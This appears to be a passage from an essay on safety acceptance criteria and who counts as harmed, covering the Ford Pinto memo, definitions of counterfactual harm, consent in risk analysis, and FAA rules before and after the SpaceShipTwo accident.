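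An analysis can still count harm to people without standing indirectly, through what people with standing would pay to reduce it. Dobes cites the point that an American analysis of acid rain could count what Americans would pay to reduce the damage in Canada but ignore what Canadians would pay. In the same way, an analysis limited to car buyers would count pedestrians' safety only to the extent that buyers were willing to pay for it.

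Analysts settle some of these questions by convenience. Australian state officials told Dobes and his colleagues that they always analysed projects from the state's point of view. But when asked whose travel time they would count for a freeway from an airport to the city centre, they said everyone's, including foreigners', because they couldn't tell residents from visitors.

Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, split the problem into where the boundary of the analysis lies, who inside it has standing, and which of their preferences count. They report that most government agencies still give only vague or permissive guidance. For vehicle safety, the boundary is usually easy to set because drivers and pedestrians live in the same country. An analyst who omits the pedestrians is therefore deciding who has standing, and can't justify the omission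 on geographic grounds.

### Ford's fuel-leakage memorandum

People's harms can be counted in a safety analysis and still be outweighed. In 1973, the Ford Motor Company wrote a memorandum on deaths from fuel leaks and fires after crashes. Its best-known calculation, which appears in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977), compares the value of preventing such fires with the cost of modifying vehicles.

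| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.53 million** |
| **Cost of modifying vehicles** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The calculation included everyone Ford expected to burn, but it still didn't justify the modification, because the cost was about 2.8 times the benefit. With the other figures unchanged, the benefit would have covered the cost if Ford had valued each death at about $689,000, or if the parts had cost less than $4 per vehicle.

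Ford took its values for death and injury from estimates by the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, which valued a death at $200,725. Part of the breakdown, reproduced by the Australian business school AGSM, shows $10,000 for the victim's pain and suffering and $900 for the funeral. Pain and suffering therefore made up about 5% of the value Ford placed on preventing a death by burning.

The memorandum became notorious through *Pinto Madness* (1977), Mother Jones' exposé of Ford's small car, the Pinto. The magazine reported that Ford's engineers had found before production that rear-end collisions easily ruptured the fuel system, but top officials had decided to build the car anyway. It also reported that, by conservative estimates, Pinto crashes had caused 500 burn deaths. In the popular version of the story, Ford calculated that paying damages to burned customers would be cheaper than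 fixing the Pinto. AGSM's summary also ends with Ford deciding, on the basis of this analysis, not to modify the car.

Gary Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, corrected this account in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). The calculation covered American cars in general and dealt with fires after rollovers, whereas the Pinto's notorious weakness was in rear-end collisions. Its dollar values represented the cost of deaths and injuries to society, not Ford's expected payments to victims. Ford had prepared the memorandum for NHTSA to argue against a stricter fuel-system rule. *Posts Tagged 'Ford'*, on Overlawyered, a blog critical of American lawsuits, recommends Schwartz's article as the best source on the case.

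The figures Mother Jones printed support two of these corrections. The heading above them refers to the "static rollover test", and Ford built only about 3.15 million Pintos in total, a quarter of the 12.5 million vehicles in the calculation. Later scholars also reject the figure of 500 deaths as far too high. None of this shows that the Pinto was safe. NHTSA found its fuel system defective in 1978.

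The corrected story is more useful than the popular one for understanding acceptance criteria. In its memorandum, Ford counted the harm to society at the government's prices and still rejected the protection. Counting the omitted harm would be the remedy if the company had weighed burned customers only against its own legal bills, as in the popular story. Changing the actual verdict would have required different prices or a different rule. For example, HSE describes a version of the utility-based criterion that requires a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A regulator applying that rule could reasonably have decided that the $137.5 million cost was not grossly disproportionate to the $49.5 million benefit.

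### Heavier cars and the people they hit

Ford's calculation weighed lives against money. Car makers can also protect occupants in ways that increase the risk to people outside the car. A change that lowers the risk to one group and raises it for another is called a *risk transfer*. Making a car heavier is a good example, because some of the transfer follows from simple mechanics.

Suppose two cars of 1,000 kg each, both travelling at 50 km/h, collide head-on and stop dead. Each car's velocity changes by 50 km/h, and a larger sudden change is more dangerous to the people inside. If one of the cars weighed 2,000 kg instead, the wreckage would move on at about 17 km/h in the heavier car's direction. The heavier car's velocity would change by about 33 km/h and the lighter car's by about 67 km/h, so the extra weight would reduce the danger to the heavier car's occupants while increasing it for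 the people in the lighter car.

The economists Michael Anderson and Maximilian Auffhammer found in records of American collisions that people were more likely to die when the vehicle that hit them was heavier, after accounting for the weight of their own car. A safety analysis that covers only a car's own occupants would count extra weight as an improvement and leave out the deaths in the other car.

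An analysis based on the total would need figures for both cars, and the answer would depend on how much the heavier car's occupants gained. A rule against making any group worse off would reject the extra weight however large that gain was. Drivers can respond by buying a heavier car themselves. If the second driver in the example also switches to 2,000 kg, both cars again change speed by 50 km/h, and each driver has paid for an extra tonne. Pedestrians can't respond this way, and the heavier models often have higher bonnets, which put them in further danger.

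## Harmed compared with what

Suppose every car in a city gets a new automatic braking system, and road deaths fall from 100 a year to 60. Of the 60 people who die, 45 would also have died under the old system, but 15 would have lived. One of the 15 might be a driver whose car braked hard for a shadow and was hit from behind by a lorry. The new system saves 55 people and kills 15, so 40 fewer people die each year.

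The 15 deaths are the *gross harm*, and the fall of 40 is the net effect. Comparing total deaths, as with the two car designs, gives only the net effect. To say how many people the new system harmed, we need a *baseline*, the situation we compare their actual one with.

### Worse off than without the event

The most widely used baseline is what would otherwise have happened. On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. If a firefighter breaks a driver's arm while pulling her from a burning car, he hasn't harmed her overall, because she would otherwise have burned to death. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem, 2012) defends the account against five objections, two of which matter a great deal for safety analysis.

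The first is *pre-emption*. A car runs a red light and kills a healthy pedestrian. If it had stopped, a second car would have killed him one second later. The first car shortened his life by only a second, so on this account it did him almost no harm. The second car never touched him, so the account implies that almost no harm was done at all, even though he was killed.

The second objection is that the account treats failing to help as harm. Hanna's *Harm: Omission, Preemption, Freedom* discusses an example by the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, though it seems more natural to say that Batman failed to benefit him. Similarly, if a car maker decides against an external airbag for pedestrians, and a pedestrian dies whom the airbag would have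 saved, the account counts the decision as a harm to her. A maker can always add another safety device, so on this account almost every design it approved would harm somebody.

Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, proposes a different baseline, which is how a person would have fared if you had left them alone. On this account, Batman didn't harm Robin because he did nothing to him. This baseline is harder to apply to the car maker, which did nothing to the pedestrian by leaving out the airbag but did put the car on the road.

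### Accounts that drop the comparison

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg described harm as a setback to a person's interests, meaning the things in which the person has a stake. This definition easily covers losses other than injury, such as lost savings. But we still have to decide whether to measure a setback against how well off the person was before or how well off they would have been otherwise.

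*Non-comparative* accounts try to avoid the question by listing conditions that are bad in themselves. In the philosopher Elizabeth Harman's version, you harm someone if you cause them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. This gives the natural answer that the first car did harm, because it caused a death. But Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object that a thief who steals half of someone's lottery winnings harms them, even though the victim is still rich. They also point out that the account relies on "cause" without explaining it, and that formal methods for finding causes use counterfactual comparisons anyway.

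*A Simple Analysis of Harm* concludes that probably neither the comparative account nor the causal ones are true. Bradley goes further, calling the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" that he thinks better-behaved notions should replace (quoted in Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022, *A Causal Analysis of Harm*). He argues that the comparative account faces counterexamples that seem fatal and that no alternative has caught on.

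A safety analyst could follow Bradley's advice without losing information by recording who lives and who dies under each system and never using the word "harm". But somebody would still have to decide whether the 15 new deaths matter beyond their effect on the total, so the disagreement would remain. The word would also be hard to remove from the law. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act.

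### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues wanted a definition of harm that a computer could use when it recommends a drug or manages an investment. They start with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80 patients in 100 recover and 20 die.

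Richens and colleagues say that doctors nevertheless prefer treatment 1, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway. Their formula captures the difference. For a set of separate possible outcomes, it is:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y<sub>ā</sub> = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}, over every possible outcome y\*

Here h is the harm, a is the action taken, x is the background (such as the patient's medical history) and y is the actual outcome. We compare a with the *default action*, ā, which would have produced the outcome Y<sub>ā</sub>. U measures how good an outcome is for the patient. P is the probability, given what actually happened, that the default would have led to outcome y\*, and it comes from a causal model of the disease and the treatment. The "max" turns negative differences into zero, so one patient's gain from the treatment can't cancel out another patient's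 harm.

Let U be 1 for a patient who recovers and 0 for one who dies, and let the default be no treatment. Suppose a patient dies after treatment 2. If the drug kills patients regardless of how they would have done without it, this patient had a 50% chance of recovering untreated:

h = 0.5 × max{0, 1 − 0} + 0.5 × max{0, 0 − 0} = 0.5

For a patient who recovers, h is zero. Since 20% of patients die, the expected harm of treatment 2 is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or ten patients in 100. The expected harm of treatment 1 is zero.

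Reversing the subtraction inside the "max" gives the benefit, which is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Subtracting the harm leaves 0.3 for both. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the net gain over the default, as in the braking system example, where 55 − 15 = 40.

A decision-maker who considers only the net gain will therefore accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit. To prevent this, Richens and colleagues subtract λh from the utility, where λ (lambda) is the *harm aversion*. At λ = 0 the two treatments score the same, and at any positive λ treatment 1 scores higher. In their model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, built from trial data, raising λ from 0 to 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. In the same model, a lower dose could remove 90% of the expected harm while reducing the treatment effect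 by only 2%.

### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues compare the outcome with a default level of utility instead of a default action. In their definition, X is the event in question, x is what actually happened and x′ is an alternative. O is the outcome for the person, o is the actual outcome and u(o) is its utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The default level is d. The event harms the person if it meets two conditions:

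- H1: u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default.
- H2: x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

The harm is *strict* if it also meets a third condition:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would really have produced, so the alternative would have been no worse.

H2 uses a definition of cause that handles pre-emption by letting us hold some other facts fixed as they actually were when we test whether one event caused another. In the two-car case, the second car did not hit the pedestrian. If we hold that fixed and remove the first car, he lives, so the first car caused his death. With d set at the utility of being alive, the first car harmed him. For the golf clubs, d can be Robin's utility without clubs, so H1 is not met and Batman did no harm. If Robin were a caddy who received new clubs from Batman every season, d would be higher and Batman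 would have harmed him.

The main example is an automated car that detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it within 8 seconds. The manufacturer assumes a driver needs 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers itself into the safety fence and injures its occupant, Bob. We can assign a utility of 0 to a severe crash with the stationary car, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 1 to no injury.

The maker says that the car could only hit the fence or do nothing. With only those options, the car harmed Bob, because we can hold fixed the fact that he didn't hit the stationary car. But it did not strictly harm him, since doing nothing would have been worse. Bob says that the car could also have alerted him and that he would have steered around the stationary car. If we add this option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The verdict depends on which options the analysts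 include in the model, and the maker usually draws up the first list.

Each group has criticised the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the right default is no treatment, because the question is about the drug. The reply works, but someone has to choose a default for each case. To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues also have analysts choose which causal routes to count, and Beckers and colleagues object that this gives analysts too much freedom to get the answer they want.

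Richens and colleagues object to Beckers and colleagues' definition with the case of an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had swum out, a different sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. The definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, which implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although no rescue could have succeeded. The objection seems fair, because the definition gives the wrong answer here, even though it handles the two cars correctly.

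### What death totals can't show

The braking example assumes that 15 people would have lived. A real city couldn't find this out by counting deaths, because nobody lives through the same year under both systems. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that outcome data generally give only a range for the number of people a change makes worse off. By its formula, a fall from 100 deaths to 60 is compatible with any number of new victims from 0 to 60. The number is 0 if all 60 would have died anyway, and 60 if the new system saved all 100 people who would have died under the old one and killed 60 others.

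Separate figures for different groups can narrow the range of how many people could be new victims. Suppose deaths among occupants fell from 80 to 30 while deaths among pedestrians rose from 20 to 30. The totals are still 100 and 60, but at least ten of the pedestrians must be new victims, which a city would hide if it published only the totals.

Some statisticians prefer to define harm by what experiments can measure. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) defines *interventionist harm* as giving a patient a treatment that lowers the expected utility of patients with the same relevant features. On this definition, treatment 2 is no more harmful than treatment 1. The braking system harms pedestrians as a group if their average risk goes up, but it harms nobody if the 15 deaths are scattered among people whose risk went down.

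Giving extra weight to harms that depend on what would otherwise have happened can also lead to absurd choices. *Russian roulette* (Gelman and Mikhaeil, 2024) compares a game that kills one player in six with one that kills one in seven. If the two results are independent, the chance that the second game kills someone the first would have spared is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42, and the chance that it spares someone the first would have killed is 6/42. Anyone who weights a death caused at more than 1.2 times a death prevented should therefore stay with the deadlier game. One of the paper's solutions is to treat each person's outcome as a chance of survival instead of a fixed fate, and then to compare 6/7 with 5/6.

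*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) replies that a judge in a criminal court could view the same numbers differently. If 6/7 of arrestees stay out of trouble under cash bail and 5/6 do when released without it, the judge might reasonably prefer release, because bail is itself a burden. Many road accidents seem closer to the roulette game. A pedestrian who leaves home two seconds later meets a different car, so it may mean little to say that a particular person would have lived.

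Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found another problem that can arise when there are three options. In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm compared with no treatment, and weak antibiotics do the same compared with strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would, so the comparisons form a circle. This happens because the measure counts how many patients lose and ignores how much each loses. Richens and colleagues' formula includes the size of the loss, so the example is a weaker objection to it. The circle also can't arise when the only outcomes are life and death.

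### Sixty people, fifteen or none

The table applies the definitions to the 60 people who die under the new braking system.

| Definition | Does the system harm the 15 who would have lived? | Does it harm the 45 who would have died anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative account | Yes | No |
| Non-comparative account | Yes | Yes, if it caused their deaths |
| Richens and colleagues, with the old system as default | Yes | No, unless analysts exclude some causal routes |
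| Beckers and colleagues, with survival as default | Yes | Yes, if it caused their deaths |
| Interventionist harm | Only if they belong to a group whose risk rose | Only if they belong to a group whose risk rose |

So the same system may harm 60 people, 15 or none under different definitions. The definitions in the table don't depend on whether the victims consented to the risk or whether anyone was at fault, though either may affect whether the harm was justified.

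The system passes a rule based on total deaths but fails one that forbids making any individual worse off, which probably every other change to a road network would fail too. Under the harm aversion of Richens and colleagues, the system's advantage over the old one is 40 − 15λ. It passes if λ is below about 2.7, meaning that a death caused counts as less than about 3.7 times as bad as a death not prevented.

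Lin (2013), in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier Than You Think*, explains why the gross figure might matter. Most people would probably accept automated cars that saved 20,000 people a year and killed 4,000 others. They would be slower to accept cars that saved 32,000 and killed 31,000, even though total deaths would still fall by 1,000. We could require a technology to save some multiple of the number it kills. Lin calls any such line arbitrary, and it is, but acceptance criteria often include numbers that no principle dictates, such as HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public.

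Lin also defends the trade by arguing that most road victims are victims by bad luck, so there is no particular reason why they should die instead of somebody else, and that nobody has a right never to be in an accident. This is convincing when the new deaths fall at random on people whose own risk has dropped, but not if most of the 15 are pedestrians and most of the 55 are occupants.

A regulator could also set a separate limit on gross harm. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a similar limit to software that helps experts classify cases. It counts a harm when an expert who would have classified a case correctly alone gets it wrong with the software, and the user sets a maximum for the expected rate of such harms. To apply a limit like this to the braking system, the city would need an estimate of the new deaths, and the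 totals alone show only that the number is between 0 and 60.

Like the rule against making any group worse off, a rule that gives extra weight to harm favours whatever is already in use. With λ = 3, a city that has the old system should refuse the new one, because 15 deaths, each counted four times, outweigh 55 lives saved. If the city already had the new system, the same rule would forbid going back, because that would save 15 people and kill 55.

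## Reasons given for leaving people out

When analysts deliberately leave people out, they usually argue that those people agreed to the risk, that someone misbehaved, that those people benefit from the product, or that the analysis would otherwise never end. Each reason has some merit, but a reason to treat people differently doesn't always justify leaving some of them out. For example, a skydiver who lands badly is in a different position from a passer-by the skydiver lands on, but an analysis can still count the harm to both.

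### Consent and the factor of 1,000

The argument from consent is that people who knowingly take a risk can't complain if it turns out badly, so regulators should concentrate on people who had no choice. In a 1969 article in *Science*, Chauncey Starr, an engineer at UCLA, compared deaths per hour of exposure with the money value of the benefit for activities such as skiing, flying and generating electricity. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that bring similar benefits.

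Starr assumed that society had found roughly the right balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, so he could work out what people find acceptable from accident statistics. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues objected in "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978) that people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't afford anything safer. The method also depends on existing arrangements being fair and on people still wanting what they wanted in the past.

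Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked 76 people in Oregon directly about the risks of 30 activities and technologies. These people thought most of the current risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that society had already struck the right balance. According to *Facts and Fears* (2009), which summarizes a later study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, Starr's hypothesis about involuntary risks may need revising. One difficulty is that involuntary risks are often also catastrophic, unfairly shared or beyond the control of the people who face them, and any of these, rather than involuntariness itself, could explain why people want stricter standards.

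The same activity can pose a voluntary risk to one person and an involuntary risk to another. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk*, discusses the complaint that officials neglect "voluntary risks, such as those involving automobiles, diet, and smoking". Driving may be voluntary, but an analyst who classes all road deaths as voluntary treats pedestrians killed by cars as if they had consented to the risk because the drivers did.

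Consent also doesn't stop an injury from being a loss. Hospitals count deaths from surgery even though the patients consented, because they need the count to judge how well surgeons perform. Consent may justify a looser acceptance criterion for the people who gave it, but analysts need to count the deaths before they can apply any criterion.

### Passengers who sign for a rocket flight

American law on commercial spaceflight relies heavily on consent. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses launches, and the current launch rule, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, sets numerical limits on the risk of casualties from debris, toxic releases and blast.

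| Group | Expected casualties per launch | Chance of becoming a casualty, for any one person |
|---|---|---|
| The public | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Workers from neighbouring operations | At most 2 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 100,000 |
| People on board | No limit | No limit |

The rule leaves people in aircraft out of the public's total and sets a separate limit for them. An older version, LegalFix's *Section 417.107*, used the same limit of 1 in 10,000 for the total but also left out people on ships. The current rule limits the chance of disabling a "critical asset", such as a facility that matters to national security, to 1 in 1,000. It also requires operators to prevent collisions with people already in orbit, such as astronauts on a space station, but it sets no limit on the risk to passengers inside the rocket.

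This gap exists because Congress barred the FAA in 2004, with some exceptions, from regulating the safety of people on board. The ban was due to end in 2012, but Congress has extended it several times, and the FAA's *Human Space Flight* gives the current end date as 1 January 2028. Until then, the operator must tell passengers in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe. The operator must also describe the known hazards, warn that there may be unknown ones, give the safety record and let passengers ask questions. Passengers then sign a consent form.

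Passengers who consent to the risk of a commercial suborbital flight cannot know from the safety record whether that risk is small or very large, because there have been too few flights. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) counts one catastrophic failure in 36 commercial suborbital launches with people on board, a rate of 2.78%. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 7.

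Starr's factor of 1,000 would raise the limit from 1 in 1,000,000 for a member of the public to 1 in 1,000 for a volunteer. NASA accepts commercial spacecraft for its own astronauts if their estimated chance of losing the crew is no more than 1 in 270, nearly four times the volunteer limit. The suborbital record is about 28 times the volunteer limit. The comparison is rough, since Starr measured risk per hour and the record contains a single accident, but passengers seem to be accepting more risk than even his generous factor would allow.

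Consent was only one reason for the ban. The Congressional Research Service calls the ban a "learning period" and explains that it lets companies develop their vehicles without rules that might burden a young industry. This argument concerns the companies' interests and would apply equally if passengers had never signed anything. The Alliance for Space Development's *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent* treats the two separately, calling for at least eight more years of the learning period but for informed consent to continue indefinitely.

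The FAA does regulate some conditions on board, including life support and crew training. It can do so because it treats the crew as part of the system that protects the public. A pilot who passes out may crash into a town, so the rules protect the pilot's air supply for the sake of people on the ground.

### The SpaceShipTwo accident

The one failure in 36 was the loss of SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic's tourist flights. Its tail booms could rotate upwards into a position called the feather, which steadied the craft during re-entry. On a test flight on 31 October 2014, the copilot was supposed to unlock the feather at 1.4 times the speed of sound but unlocked it just after 0.8. Aerodynamic forces pushed the feather open and the craft broke up, killing him and seriously injuring the pilot. Wreckage fell along a 33-mile stretch of Californian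 desert but hurt no one on the ground.

NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015), a report by US accident investigators, describes a hazard analysis by Scaled that never considered that a pilot might unlock the feather too early. Federal rules required the analysis to cover human error, but the FAA renewed Scaled's permit before noticing that it fell short. In July 2013 the FAA waived the requirement, although Scaled hadn't requested a waiver.

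The FAA based its waiver decision on whether the flights would endanger the public or property, and cited the remote test area among other reasons (FAA, 2013). When investigators asked why it hadn't told Scaled to correct the analysis, the FAA replied that the gaps raised no public safety issue. No member of the public was hurt on this flight.

The NTSB still found several faults with how the FAA had separated public safety from crew safety. To reduce the burden on Scaled, FAA managers had filtered out staff questions that didn't directly concern public safety. One evaluator complained that the answers came back "so washed out, it's not even what we asked for in the beginning". The NTSB concluded that the lack of a defined line between public safety and mission safety had interfered with the evaluation. Some features of a vehicle affect both. For example, if a cockpit lever causes a craft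 to break up, the danger to people on the ground depends on where the craft is, so an evaluator can't estimate the public's risk without asking about the lever.

The waiver also relied on pilot training to prevent the errors it excused Scaled from analysing. Nobody at the FAA checked the promised precautions. For example, the notice mentioned two chase planes, but only one flew on the day of the accident. A Scaled engineer said the company saw the waiver "as a way to relieve responsibilities".

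The finding most relevant to consent is the NTSB's conclusion that Scaled had not made sure its test pilots understood the danger of unlocking the feather early. The only documented discussions with the two accident pilots about the loads on the tail took place more than three years before the accident, and were based on the assumption that a system failure, not a pilot, would unlock the feather. Both men had agreed to a dangerous job, but it is hard to see how they could have consented to a risk that their employer had not properly explained.

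### When somebody misbehaved

Scaled's programme manager told investigators that the company had counted on the pilot "to do the right thing". Car makers can say the same about drivers and pedestrians. An injury that proper behaviour would have prevented then seems to have been caused by the person rather than the product.

Blame is relevant to who should pay, but investigators can count the loss without deciding who was to blame. The NTSB doesn't assign fault, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. The agency could still establish that one man had died and that the design had no barrier to prevent the mistake that killed him.

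Many courts also distinguish the loss from the payment, by reducing compensation in proportion to the injured person's share of the fault. Suppose a pedestrian suffers losses of $100,000 and a court finds her 40% to blame. The driver pays her $60,000 and she bears the other $40,000. An $80,000 precaution that would have prevented the accident would have been worth buying, because it costs less than the $100,000 loss, but an analyst who counted only the $60,000 in compensation would reject it.

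Fault is an even weaker reason for leaving people out when the person at fault isn't the one who gets hurt. If a car maker's analysis leaves out crashes that drunk drivers cause, it also leaves out the sober pedestrians they hit.

The better argument for considering fault is about incentives. If makers protect people from the results of carelessness, some people will take less care, and careful buyers will pay for protection they rarely need. This may well happen, but analysts can include the estimated change in behaviour in their figures. That change could justify crediting a precaution with less benefit, but not giving the careless person's death a weight of zero.

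Blaming people for mistakes also tends to hide how predictable those mistakes are. Over enough flights, some pilot will probably pull a lever too early, even though nobody knows which one. SpaceNews reported that NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt asked why a single human failure should be acceptable when the equivalent mechanical failure would not be. After the accident, Virgin Galactic added a device that stops pilots from unlocking the feather too soon, whether or not they would deserve blame for the mistake.

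Blaming the victim can make a danger look as if it has gone away. John Adams, who studies how people respond to risk, points out in *Risky Business* that British roads killed about three times as many children in 1922, when there was a national 20 mph limit and hardly any traffic, as they did when he was writing. By then, parents thought the streets so dangerous that they no longer let their children out, so the fall in deaths didn't mean the streets had become three times safer to play in. Adams asks whether we should remove the threat or keep children away from it. If we blame the child who runs into the road, we have already chosen to keep children away, and the accident figures won't include their lost freedom to play outside.

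### When the exposed person gains

It seems fair to ask people who gain from a product to bear more of its risk. HSE's limit for workers, for example, is ten times as high as its limit for the public. Starr's article also seemed to show that the risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that is twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted.

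His relation doesn't depend on whether the people who face the risk also get the benefit. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks this matters a great deal. In his view, each person has a claim not to have others expose them to risk, and anyone who overrides that claim must be able to justify it to that person. A larger benefit for somebody else isn't enough. He and his colleague Hélène Hermansson recommend identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides on it, and then asking how far these groups overlap. The table does this for cars and rocket flights.

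| Person | Exposed? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Yes | Yes | Partly, by choosing the car |
| Child in the back seat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pedestrian | Yes | Little, from that trip | No |
| Space tourist | Yes | Yes | Partly, by signing up |
| Test pilot | Yes | Yes, from wages | Partly, by taking the job |
| Resident under the flight path | Yes | Little | No |
| Owner of the manufacturer | Not as an owner | Yes, from sales | Yes |

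The argument from benefit is strongest for the driver and the tourist, but it is incomplete even for them, because the benefit comes from the trip and not from a defect in the vehicle. A space tourist can choose whether to fly, but can't choose between two designs of feather lock. If a cheap barrier would prevent a fatal mistake, the value of the view from space doesn't justify omitting the barrier.

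The argument fits the SpaceShipTwo waiver badly. The FAA judged the waiver to be in the public interest because the test flights would stimulate economic growth, encourage new technology and create business opportunities. Most of those gains would go to people who weren't on board. The two pilots were paid, but they faced nearly all the risk, and the FAA and Scaled made the decisions about the hazard analysis.

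People who think only totals matter will find Hansson's approach too protective of those who lose out. Suppose a road authority can afford one of two projects. The first would prevent ten deaths a year among drivers, and the second would prevent three among residents who never drive. If the authority chooses the second because drivers benefit from the road, seven more people die each year. The drivers who die are individuals too, and it is hard to explain to their families why their lives counted for less.

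Hansson allows people to expose one another to risks as part of a fair system that benefits each of them. This is less strict than forbidding any change that leaves someone worse off, and it doesn't rule out roads. A resident might accept some danger from traffic because ambulances and deliveries use the same road.

The disagreement matters less for the list of losses than it seems, because both views require the analysis to include beneficiaries. Someone who cares only about totals has to count a driver's death like any other, and someone who agrees with Hansson has to know about the driver's risk to justify it to the driver.

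### Keeping the analysis finite

Judges have long worried about unlimited liability. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender sued accountants over a careless audit prepared for somebody else. Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the opinion, warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Courts have also limited what a manufacturer owes based on the product's intended use. Engineers use stopping rules for similar reasons.

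But a large and nameless group isn't necessarily hard to analyse. The launch rule covers everyone on the ground without requiring operators to identify them. An operator estimates where debris might fall and how many people are likely to be there, then multiplies the probabilities. The analysis stays finite because the rule limits the kinds of hazard and sets numerical cut-offs in places. For example, when operators warn the public about where debris may land, the warning area has to contain all the dangerous debris from normal flight with 97% probability.

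The rule leaves out the people who would be easiest to count. SpaceShipTwo carried two people, whose names and seats were known before the flight, so they were not left out because there were too many of them to count.

Lack of time is a better excuse for leaving people out. The FAA had 120 days to review an application for an experimental permit, and its staff told the NTSB that they felt political pressure to finish even when they were uncomfortable with an application. A reviewer in that position has to drop some questions, and those about people outside the agency's mandate are an obvious choice. But the reviewer may not know which questions are about those people until the answers arrive.

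Analysts can usually save time more safely by being less precise about everyone than by leaving some people out. They could put people into broad groups, make a rough upper estimate of each group's risk, and study in detail only the groups with high estimates. A group with a rough estimate is still in the analysis, and a reviewer can ask for a better estimate.

### Who gets to define risk

These four reasons can sound technical when they appear in the scope of a standard or the wording of a statute. Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope argued in "Defining Risk" (1984) that there is no single correct definition of risk. Choosing one is a political act, because it expresses a view of which harms matter. They pointed out that the choice can affect who wins a policy debate, which safety measures get money and who holds power.

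Slovic (1999) wrote that defining risk is "an exercise in power" and gave American coal mining as an example. Between 1950 and 1970, mining became safer as measured by accidental deaths per million tons of coal, but more dangerous as measured by deaths per thousand miners. Both can happen when better machines let fewer miners dig more coal. In a hypothetical case, 100,000 miners dig 100 million tons in one year and 100 of them die. In a later year, 40,000 miners dig 150 million tons and 60 die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 1 to 0.4, while deaths per thousand miners have risen from 1 to 1.5. A mine owner will probably prefer the first measure and a union the second.

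There is still a good case for leaving much of the work to experts. *Risk Within Reason*, by the economists Richard Zeckhauser and Kip Viscusi, points out that people find it very hard to tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, although the second is 100 times as large. If frightening but tiny risks get most of the money, more people die of ordinary ones. Experts can also speak for people who will never attend a public meeting, such as a child in the back seat of a car. But Zeckhauser and Viscusi add that even scientists may not appreciate how much more can be gained by reducing the larger risk.

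This is a strong argument for letting experts estimate probabilities, but a weaker one for letting them decide what to count. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found that experts' ratings of risk closely followed the number of deaths per year. The public's ratings didn't, even when people estimated the deaths fairly well, because they also considered things like the chance of a catastrophe. Better statistics wouldn't have removed that part of the disagreement.

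Experts don't always favour the narrower definition. At the FAA, engineers who had worked on the space shuttle wanted to ask Scaled more questions, but colleagues who knew less about spaceflight edited their questions heavily. Left to themselves, the engineers would probably have examined the danger to the crew more closely than Congress had asked the agency to.

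## How car makers and courts left out pedestrians and occupants

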